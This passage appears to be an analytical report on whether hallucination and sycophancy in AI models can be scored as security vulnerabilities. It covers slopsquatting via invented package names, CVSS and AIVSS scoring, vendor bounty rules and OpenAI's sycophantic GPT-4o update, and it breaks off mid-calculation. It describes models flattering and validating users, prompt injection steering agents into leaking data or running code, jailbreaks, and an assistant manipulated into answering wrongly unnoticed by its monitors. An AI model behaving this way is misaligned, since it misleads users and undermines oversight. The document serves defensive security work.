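# Scoring the exploitability of hallucination and sycophancy in AI models

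## Model flaws, vulnerabilities and what the scores measure

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and write text in response to requests. Two of their most common flaws are hallucination and sycophancy. Hallucination is output that presents something false or non-existent as real. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. Both are non-adversarial flaws because they arise from ordinary training, not from an intent to cause harm, and appear in ordinary use without an attacker.

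Attackers can still exploit these flaws, a step security researchers call weaponization. For example, models that write software sometimes invent the name of a package, a bundle of ready-made code that other programs use. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers the invented name in a public registry such as PyPI or npm, from which programmers install packages by name, and waits for a programmer to follow the model's advice. Security teams have used numerical scores for years to rank weaknesses in ordinary software. Whether those scores can rank flaws like these depends on what the flaws are and what the scores measure.

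### Why models invent things

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as overconfident, plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausibility makes such errors troublesome because a wrong date in the right format might fool a reader.

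Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate the text it reads. Producing a true statement is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is true. So they imagine a judge who faces a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. The rate at which the model produces errors, err, then has a lower bound in terms of the rate at which it misjudges them, err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"):

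err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays both corrections are small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to produce good calibration. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so the judge can do little better than guess on those it has not seen, and its errors raise the bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The same reasoning suggests that models will invent package names. Package names follow conventions, so a made-up one looks right, but whether anybody has registered it is arbitrary.

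Kalai and colleagues argue that later training, which could teach a model to admit ignorance, often teaches it to guess instead, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model scores higher by always guessing than by abstaining when unsure, so developers who tune for the benchmarks end up rewarding guesses.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a model that said nothing else would never err, though it would be useless. The difference matters fairly little to a security team, because neither result provides a permanent fix, which a software vendor normally offers for a bug.

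### Sycophancy and deference

The usual explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how bias in these comparisons affects both the reward model and the language model. If people favour answers that match the user's premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. Further training then makes the language model more sycophantic whenever agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones.

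People favour agreement rather weakly, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which graded 41,783 examples from three datasets of human judgments. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. The preference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena still favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured the less validating one.

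Human taste for flattery is probably only part of the cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested two other possible causes. Automated judges whose grading rules stressed values such as supportiveness or empathy raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with rules that downplayed them, though only in one small model and with values chosen to show the effect. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This second effect involves no training, so whoever controls the text before a question has some influence over how readily a model agrees.

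Researchers do not agree on what should count as sycophancy. Wu and Wei (2026, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*) use a strict definition, in which the model must know that the claim is false, because otherwise it may agree out of ignorance. They therefore built their sycophancy data only from facts that a small model had judged correctly in both a true and a false version. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*) apply a similar filter. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, they count the case only if the model answers 6 when asked neutrally, which is all that "know" means here.

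The filter lets Vennemeyer and colleagues compare how a model internally represents agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones. In Qwen3-30B, the internal directions for the two are almost identical in the early layers (a cosine similarity of about 0.99) and almost unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). Exaggerated praise has a separate direction throughout. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour with little effect on the others. Training a model not to flatter users may therefore leave its agreement with false claims unchanged.

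*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy by a cue from the user, a shift by the model towards that cue, and a resulting loss of what it calls epistemic integrity, such as a premise left unexamined or a caveat left out. It rejects factual error as the test, and a reply can meet all three conditions without containing a false sentence. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that none of the studies it reviewed measured whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic. Where nobody measures this, it prefers a term like "agreeableness bias". *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 106 experts, of whom 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. The experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify, so two analysts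 who each scored "sycophancy" could easily be scoring different things.

An attacker has no reason to care why a model agrees. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) lists perceived authority, uncertainty, social harmony and the avoidance of conflict among the causes of agreement. If a message claims that the security team has approved a package, a model that accepts the claim out of ignorance is as useful to the attacker as one that "knows" better and gives way. The claim may also come from a web page, an e-mail or a comment in a file, in which case there is no user to please. The wider term "deference to claims" means accepting an unverified statement about facts, authority or safety, whoever makes it. The strict definition of sycophancy suits research on mechanisms, but it excludes the cases of ignorance that an attacker might look for first.

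### From a flaw to a harm

People often use "flaw", "vulnerability", "exploit" and "harm" loosely, which causes much of the disagreement over scoring. A coding agent, for example, is an AI system that writes code and also runs commands, installs software or changes files. If the model inside it tends to invent a particular package name, that tendency is a flaw. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use to break its security. The agent has one if it installs any package the model names without checking where the package came from. The exploit is the means of using that weakness, here a malicious package under the invented name. If the package copies a company's passwords, the theft is the harm.

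A model flaw does not always lead to a vulnerability, an exploit or harm. If an agent invents package names but can install only from an approved list, an attacker cannot exploit the flaw by registering one of those names. An agent that can install any package is vulnerable even if nobody has registered an invented name yet. Harm can also occur without an exploit, as when a lawyer relies on a court ruling that the model made up.

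Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability also depends on the object being examined. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), which specifies the best-known scoring standard, locates a vulnerability in a component of a system that has a coherent function and a set of security policies. A coding agent fits that description easily, and much better than a bare model that nobody has yet connected to anything.

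### Severity, exploitability, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm exploiting a flaw would cause, usually combined with how hard the flaw is to exploit. Exploitability is only how easily an attacker can use the flaw. The likelihood that anyone will use it is separate, and depends on what attackers want, what else they could attack and whether they know about the flaw. Risk combines that likelihood with the loss a particular organization would suffer.

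A weakness can be high in severity but low in risk. It may be trivial to exploit and give an attacker complete control of a machine, yet go unused for years because the software runs on a few dozen computers that hold nothing of value. FIRST's user guide to an earlier version of its standard has a section titled "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk".

### How CVSS v4.0 works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer-security response teams, owns the standard and released version 4.0 in November 2023. The core of the score is a set of Base metrics, which describe features of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and across users. Five of these metrics concern exploitability.

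| Metric | What the analyst asks | Values, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | From how far away can the attacker reach the system? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity | Must the attacker get round defences built into the system? | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements | Does success depend on conditions that arise by themselves in normal operation? | None, Present |
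| Privileges Required | What access must the attacker already hold? | None, Low, High |
| User Interaction | Must another person take part, and how deliberately? | None, Passive, Active |

Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements are easy to confuse. Attack Complexity covers security measures the attacker must overcome, such as a secret key they must first obtain, and ignores how many attempts the attack takes. Attack Requirements covers attacks that work only under certain conditions, such as when two processes happen to run in a particular order. A model that invents a package name in only some runs seems to belong there too. But the metric has only two values, so a name that appears in half of runs would get the same value as one that appears once in two hundred.

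The analyst also assumes that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the vulnerability. When scoring an invented package name, the analyst therefore ignores the work of finding out which names a model tends to invent.

The impact metrics measure how a successful attack affects confidentiality (who can read information), integrity (whether someone can alter it) and availability (whether the system still runs). Each is rated High, Low or None. The analyst rates them once for the vulnerable system and once for subsequent systems, which are any others the attack also harms. If an attacker takes over a coding agent and uses its credentials to empty a separate database, the agent is the vulnerable system and the database is a subsequent system.

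Analysts write their choices as a vector string, a row of abbreviations separated by slashes. In an example that FIRST gives, this is the part on exploitability:

`AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:H/UI:N`

These values mean that the attacker can act over a network, has no built-in defence to get round, and needs no special conditions or action by anyone else, but must already have something like an administrator's rights. The impact values are `VC:L/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`, where an initial V means the vulnerable system and an initial S means subsequent ones. A successful attack exposes some information in the vulnerable system and lets the attacker alter some of it, but doesn't interrupt service or affect any other system.

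The numbers come from expert judgment. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups of comparable severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and spread the resulting ranking over the scale, with small adjustments inside each group. A score therefore shows a place in that ranking, so an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4. The bands are Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0), with None for a score of zero. In *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, CERT/CC, a long-established centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities, derives the same bands from the same inputs but leaves out the number, on the grounds that people often misuse it.

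CVSS allows for evidence about attackers through a Threat metric called Exploit Maturity, which takes the value Attacked, Proof-of-Concept or Unreported. Environmental metrics let an organization adjust the score to its own defences and needs. If nobody fills in Exploit Maturity, the calculation assumes the worst case, Attacked. It is often left blank, since the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) does not provide Threat or Environmental assessments. Most readers therefore see a reasonable worst-case score, calculated as though attacks were already under way.

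Other tools give different information about a software vulnerability that has a public CVE identifier. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that organizations use to choose an action.

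All of these tools were developed for software faults that a vendor can identify and usually repair. There are three views on how developers and defenders should rank flaws such as hallucination and deference to claims, which arise from ordinary training and which attackers may or may not exploit. The first is that these are quality and safety faults, which developers should reduce because they mislead people, and that vulnerability scores are unsuitable for them. The second is that they need a severity score adapted from software security, similar to the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from the security foundation OWASP or the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). The third is that developers and defenders should rank them by evidence of exploitation, giving a flaw higher priority when attackers use it or show signs that they soon will.

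## The case that these are quality and safety faults, not vulnerabilities

Software and AI companies state the first view most clearly, in their rules for which reports their security teams will take. These companies do not say that hallucination and sycophancy are harmless. The largest of them ask for reports of such faults but want them sent to the people who train the models. They give two main reasons, and the history of one ChatGPT update provides a third that is probably better than either.

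### The missing security boundary

Red Hat, which sells business software built on open-source code, states the distinction most plainly: "We do not classify AI safety issues as security vulnerabilities." It counts a flaw in the AI models it supplies as a security flaw only if someone can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it rates these flaws on a four-point scale from Low to Critical. A flaw is Critical if an attacker can easily use it to read, modify or delete other users' data, or to perform a privileged action in another user's name, without that user doing anything. Red Hat treats unexpected behaviour as an AI safety issue if it damages none of the three properties and falls outside the purpose set out in the model card (the developer's published description of a model).

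If a user asks a chatbot for somebody's birthday and gets the wrong date, nobody has read a file without permission and no attacker has gained anything. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, compare this to a spell-checker improving the grammar of an abusive or false message, which nobody could submit as a bug. On this reading, AI differs mainly in how much harm people expect the vendor to prevent.

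Microsoft applies the same reasoning in more detail. In its classification for AI systems, the severity of a prompt injection (text from an untrusted source that a model wrongly treats as instructions) depends on its security impact. An injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data is Critical if the victim doesn't have to click on anything and Important if the victim does. Microsoft assesses content faults separately, as in or out of scope, and gives them no severity rating. One category it investigates is false or misleading content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". Nobody intends a hallucination, so it seems to fall outside that category, although Microsoft says its list is not exhaustive.

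Drawing the line here helps keep vulnerability registers usable. A model with hundreds of millions of users makes false statements all day, and nobody could act on a register that listed each one as a vulnerability. Red Hat's test at least gives an analyst a criterion to apply.

### No single patch

A software company can usually fix a vulnerability by finding the faulty code, changing it and sending out an update. A tendency spread through a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, has no single faulty part that an engineer can change. OpenAI made this argument in the 2023 rules for its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who report security faults. TechTarget quotes the rules as saying that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

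Google makes a more practical argument in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), which asks users to report worrying content through each product's feedback function because that function records the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour, and a bounty hunter's report might well omit them. Once the teams have diagnosed it, the remedy is "long-term, model-wide safety training".

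*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains more fully how models differ from ordinary software. Everyone expects a machine-learning model to make mistakes, so a single mistake proves little. In the paper's example, a report that a spam filter missed one e-mail is of little use, and even thousands of missed e-mails may require only fresh training data. But a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable, because the vendor may have to change how it operates. Fixing a model can also mean retraining it, changing its architecture or narrowing the statement of what it is for. Users of an online model often cannot tell which version they have, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce a problem once the company has changed the model.

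Companies rarely cite the impossibility of a patch when they refuse some kind of AI fault. Piao and colleagues found only two such cases in the policies they analysed. The most common reason was that the fault had no demonstrable security impact (eight cases), followed by the claim that the behaviour was expected (seven), poor reproducibility (five) and low risk (four).

This is also the weaker argument. The difficulty of repairing a fault determines which remedies are available, but not how urgently people need one. A security team that cannot patch a fault can still restrict what the affected system can do, or watch for attempts to exploit the fault. Piao and colleagues are worried that AI vendors appear to ship products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly. They also point out that ordinary computers are too complex to be fully secure, yet people still rank their weaknesses.

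### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a flaw of this kind caused trouble on a large scale without any attacker. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

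The cause was how OpenAI combined its training signals. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update brought together several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

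Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on them probably increased sycophancy too. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said only that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

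The tests before release missed the problem partly because none of the required ones measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was doing research on related matters. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released the update.

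By OpenAI's account, the safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. The process was therefore strictest for harms involving an adversary, and the fault that got through did not involve one.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. This helped only because OpenAI had an earlier version that was less sycophantic. The rollback undid a recent change and left GPT-4o with whatever sycophancy it had before, so it does not refute the claim that model faults have no patch.

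The episode involved no break-in, and an analyst scoring the update with CVSS would find no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and therefore no impact to rate. Yet OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and it acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. A New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode. OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the update harmed, so the case is better evidence of how many were exposed than of how badly anyone suffered. It still shows that a ranking built around attackers can leave out a serious fault.

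OpenAI's response shows that a fault can be treated as a quality problem and still be taken seriously. The company committed to letting hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems block a launch, even when it has only indirect measurements or testers' impressions as evidence. Blocking a launch is a heavier consequence than most vulnerability scores lead to. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's longer account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". Engineers have long handled outages this way, without needing to find a culprit.

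More general evidence also supports this view, though less firmly. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 incidents that involved companies in their sample and were recorded in a public database up to 2024. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents, misinformation for 15% (nearly all of it false or misleading information), and privacy breaches for 11%. However, the database relies heavily on press reports and public submissions, so it over-represents visible failures and may miss security faults that companies fix quietly or attacks that go unnoticed.

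### What the companies' rules cover

Piao and colleagues drew their 264 AI companies from product lists kept by the market-research firm Gartner and studied the companies' policies up to August 2025. They found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related faults in their policies.

The finding that hallucination is often out of scope rests on only seven policies that mentioned it, six of which excluded it. Policies were more evenly split on harmful or insecure output, with ten accepting it and twelve refusing. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted such reports, as did all eight that mentioned authorization failures. Piao and colleagues conclude that companies are most likely to accept an AI fault when the policy describes it by the security property it violates. A report that "the agent runs code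 from a stranger" might therefore be more likely to be accepted than one that "the model hallucinates", even if both describe the same events.

Only seven companies explicitly ruled out AI reports altogether, while 115 had a reporting channel but had not updated its rules for AI. It is hard to tell from outdated rules whether a company would act on an AI report. For example, the policy for the coding tool Cursor did not mention AI faults, but its makers still patched one that allowed a prompt injection to make its agent run arbitrary code.

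The main laboratories have since become more explicit. OpenAI's (2025) policy for assigning CVE identifiers excludes model hallucinations and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Anthropic limits its public bounty to faults in its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 rules exclude hallucinations by name and give a separate e-mail address for concerns about model safety.

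Google has run a separate reward programme for AI faults since October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top standard reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a leading product. Google told researchers that such a programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* includes hallucinations among these issues.

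OpenAI has since moved some way from a strict division. In March 2026 it opened a second bounty, for safety, which accepts some faults that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It covers text from an attacker that takes control of a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if this works at least half the time. It also covers other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the reporter can point to plausible and material harm. An agent that acts on a false claim in a web page might qualify under either category. The safety and security teams may also pass reports to each other. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns.

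OpenAI decides case by case on faults that fit none of its listed types, and asks for both a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The patching argument applies again to the second condition, because someone who reports that a model tends to invent package names can easily describe a path to harm but may have no discrete remediation step to suggest.

### Reporting flaws in general

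Some researchers accept that many model faults are not vulnerabilities but propose a wider reporting system that would cover them. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an established practice, a researcher tells the vendor first and the public later, once the vendor has had time to act. Cattell and colleagues would extend this practice to flaws, which they define as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Red Hat uses almost the same words to describe the safety issues that it does not count as vulnerabilities.

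Cattell and colleagues' scheme begins with a more detailed model card, which states the model's purpose and limits so that people can judge its behaviour against them. If users commonly use the model for something its makers did not foresee, the scope can grow to include it. An automated process helps reporters submit a problem and others reproduce it. The scheme has an independent panel settle disputes between reporter and vendor because either side can mislead. A reporter may collect damning examples that fall within a model's normal error rate, and a vendor may dismiss a valid report with statistics that no outsider can check.

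The definition is weak on hallucination because the developer writes the model card, and the scope it describes includes known limitations. A developer who lists "may invent facts" as a limitation could then argue that an invented fact is expected behaviour and not a flaw. Companies already argue this way. The travel firm Skyscanner's policy, for example, calls some issues "an acceptable behavior from LLM models". The spam filter example suggests an answer. A model's tendency to invent package names is a known limitation, but the discovery that it repeatedly invents one particular name, which anyone may register, is closer to a method for getting past the filter.

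Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, avoid much of this difficulty by defining a flaw more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require malicious intent or harm that has already happened. They compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and built an open-source reporting form.

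The longest existing form, from the security organization MITRE, had 53 fields, and one of OpenAI's had seven. Reporters told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Developers in particular said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most forms asked only for the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box.

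FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both groups by having reporters classify the problem first. Their answers determine which further questions appear, so the form has between 17 and 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The system then produces a standardized report that software can read. Reporters can download the report and send it themselves, or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Sending it to several places matters because recipients of AI flaw reports do not normally share them, even when the same flaw affects many companies' models.

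A useful report on an invented package name would give the model and version, any coding agent involved, the requests that produced the name and how often it appeared. It would also say which registry the name belongs to and whether anyone has registered it. With that information, a developer could check the claim, and an agent's maker could see whether the agent would install the package. These proposals mainly concern how a report reaches someone who can judge it, and they largely leave that person to rank reports by likely harm.

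### A report with nowhere to go

The main objection to the quality-and-safety view is that if security teams exclude a fault, there may be nobody to report it to when an attacker can use it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes an attempt to report such a fault. Churilov, an independent researcher, had compiled a list of more than a hundred package names that five recent models all invented. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list to the security team at PyPI and to Socket, a company that looks for malicious packages.

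Socket judged that outsiders could not exploit six of the 18 npm names on the list. PyPI's team reported that 41 of the submitted names could still be registered despite its list of prohibited names and its spelling rules, but it did not say which ones. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support portal directed reports about the registry to a bug bounty that Churilov considered unsuited to academic disclosure.

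A day after sending the list privately, Churilov accidentally published it in an online code repository and an open archive, and did not notice until 23 July. The list stayed in the repository's history until November, and a copy somebody else made is still public. Even without such a mistake, it is hard to time the disclosure of this kind of flaw. A vulnerability report normally stays private until a patch is ready, but models go on producing invented names after a report, so nobody can say when publication becomes safe unless the registries block the names first.

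This is one researcher's account of one attempt, and npm might have handled the report properly if it had gone through the bounty. But others would probably have similar trouble under the laboratories' rules. Anthropic's bounty excludes hallucinations and, at the company's discretion, "dependency hijacking", which covers attacks through the packages that a program relies on. A report on slopsquatting could fall under both exclusions. It could still go to the e-mail address for safety concerns, but the people who read it there might be better placed to retrain a model than to stop an imminent attack.

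The experience also weakens the patching argument. Nobody can completely remove a model's tendency to invent names with one change, but a registry can prohibit a particular name, and the maker of a coding agent can restrict it to approved packages. These discrete fixes are made by organizations other than the one that trained the model, which helps explain why a report can go unhandled. FLARE-AI's method of sending one report to several recipients would work well here if registries took part. None of the 32 organizations that Longpre and colleagues consulted was a package registry.

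Vendors can defend excluding these reports on the grounds of volume. Piao and colleagues describe vendors as struggling to encourage AI reports without attracting large numbers that have no bearing on security. A security team that had to read every complaint about a wrong answer would have less time to deal with break-ins. That is a reason to sort reports and pass them on, as OpenAI's two bounty teams may now do, but not to turn reporters away.

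Most of the quality-and-safety view survives the objection. A bare model crosses no security boundary when it invents a package name, and Red Hat or Microsoft could treat an agent that installs the package as vulnerable without changing their definitions. Sycophancy can also do harm that no vulnerability score would measure. But the security team may still need to hear about a fault that is not a vulnerability.

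The objection also somewhat weakens the view as a way of ranking flaws. A developer who ranks them by the harm they do in ordinary use will rightly put the sycophancy of the April update near the top. The same ranking would put an invented package name close to the bottom, because a programmer who tries to install the package gets an error message and looks for another. Yet nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that an attacker has registered the name. General work on quality helps somewhat, since a model that invents fewer names gives attackers fewer to register. But a developer could halve the average rate of invention without affecting the few names that recur most reliably, which are the ones an attacker would choose.

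## The case for a severity score adapted to AI

Supporters of an adapted severity score want to rate what could happen once an attacker registers a package name that a model invented, which a ranking by harm in ordinary use leaves out. They keep the basic method of CVSS, in which analysts answer a fixed set of questions about each weakness, and add questions about what AI systems can do.

Two fairly detailed severity scores exist for AI. OWASP designed AIVSS for flaws in AI agents, which plan and carry out actions with software tools. Anthropic drafted CJS for jailbreaks that get past a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

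### Why developers and governments want a common scale

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newly released model, Claude Fable 5, after officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic withdrew the model from the public entirely. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June, it also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks.

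Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic called it narrow and said the evidence was only verbal, while the administration stressed that the partner who reported it was highly credible. These statements barely address the same question, since Anthropic's is mostly about the jailbreak and the administration's is about the partner.

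Anthropic argues that a common scale would let developers and governments describe such risks consistently. With one, both sides would have known which facts to establish, such as whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything that existing tools did not, though no scale could have settled what the researchers had managed to do.

A company that buys agents from several suppliers has a similar problem, because each supplier describes flaws in the terms it prefers. AIVSS takes its 0 to 10 range and its severity bands from CVSS, so a security team can enter the results in the software it already uses. But OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable with CVSS Base scores, which a team could easily forget if it keeps both in one list.

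OWASP also argues that CVSS alone understates flaws in agents. Its example is SQL injection, an old attack in which someone slips database commands into the text that a program accepts. OWASP supposes that the flaw has a CVSS score of 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. An agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret its contents and e-mail them to a competitor without further instructions. OWASP calls the agent's abilities a "force multiplier" and would raise the flaw's severity from High to Critical.

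CVSS can express more of an agent's power than the example suggests. Version 4.0 has separate metrics for harm to subsequent systems, and OWASP tells analysts to score them according to everything a compromised agent can reach. This counts part of the agent's power before AIVSS adds anything. In one of OWASP's cases, an agent's connection to internal development systems raises its CVSS score and then adds points under AIVSS.

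The CVSS Base metrics do not measure whether a person approves an AI agent's actions, whether the agent's memory carries a false instruction into later tasks, or whether anyone could later reconstruct what it did. All of these affect how much an attacker can do with a small flaw.

### How AIVSS builds a score

The latest version of AIVSS, 0.8, dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The analyst first scores the flaw with CVSS v4.0 to get a score, B. OWASP does not accept CVSS v3.1 scores because that older version structures its metrics differently.

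The analyst then rates the agent on ten factors, scoring each 0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is present in a limited form and 1 if it is fully present.

| Factor | Earns 0 | Earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always in the loop | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | It has no tools, or can only read | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services |
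| Language | Only structured inputs control it | Requests in ordinary language directly drive its plans and tools |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its environment drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input leads to the same action | Its behaviour varies widely and guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Logs make every decision traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted |
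| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

An agent scores half a point for Tools if it can write as well as read, but only through a short list of approved tools. It scores half a point for Persistence if it keeps no memory between sessions. F, the sum of the ten ratings, ranges from 0 to 10.

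Next comes a threat multiplier, T, which depends on the state of known attacks. It is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The uplift is the amount that the agent's abilities add to the CVSS score:

uplift = (10 − B) × F/10 × T

The term 10 − B is the gap between the CVSS score and the top of the scale. The other two terms determine how much of that gap the agent's abilities add to the score. In OWASP's SQL injection example, the gap is two points, and a factor sum of 5 with a published exploit raises the score from 8.0 to 9.0, the lowest score in the Critical band.

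Finally, the analyst multiplies the total by a mitigation factor, M:

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

M is 1.00 if protections are absent or weak, 0.83 if partial and 0.67 if strong. OWASP counts protections as strong only if somebody has validated them and they work consistently under real operating conditions. The analyst rounds the result to the nearest tenth and looks up the severity band.

By default, analysts use 0.97 for T and 1.00 for M, both close to the worst case. OWASP justifies the value for T by arguing that attacks on agents often require only ordinary sentences, not programming, and that attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. It justifies the value for M by arguing that protections for agents are often incomplete or untested. Both defaults seem sensible as precautions, but the lower limit of 0.67 is less well supported. OWASP describes it as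 a provisional value that the designers agreed on, and intends to adjust it as organizations report how well their protections work.

### A worked case

Of the ten cases OWASP works through, the one with the largest uplift best shows how the parts combine. In that case, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers without alerting the people who monitor it. OWASP sets the CVSS exploitability metrics to `AV:N/AC:H/AT:N/PR:N/UI:A` and the impact metrics to `VC:L/VI:L`, with None for the other four impact metrics.

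The attacker works over a network and needs no account, but must bypass safety filters. The attack does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity, and its CVSS score is 2.1, which is rated Low.

The assistant earns full points for Language, Context, Non-determinism, Opacity, Persistence and Self-modification. It earns half a point for Autonomy, because the attack needs continuing interaction with a person, and nothing for Tools, Identity or Multi-agent. F is therefore 6.5. With T at 0.97, the uplift is

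(10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

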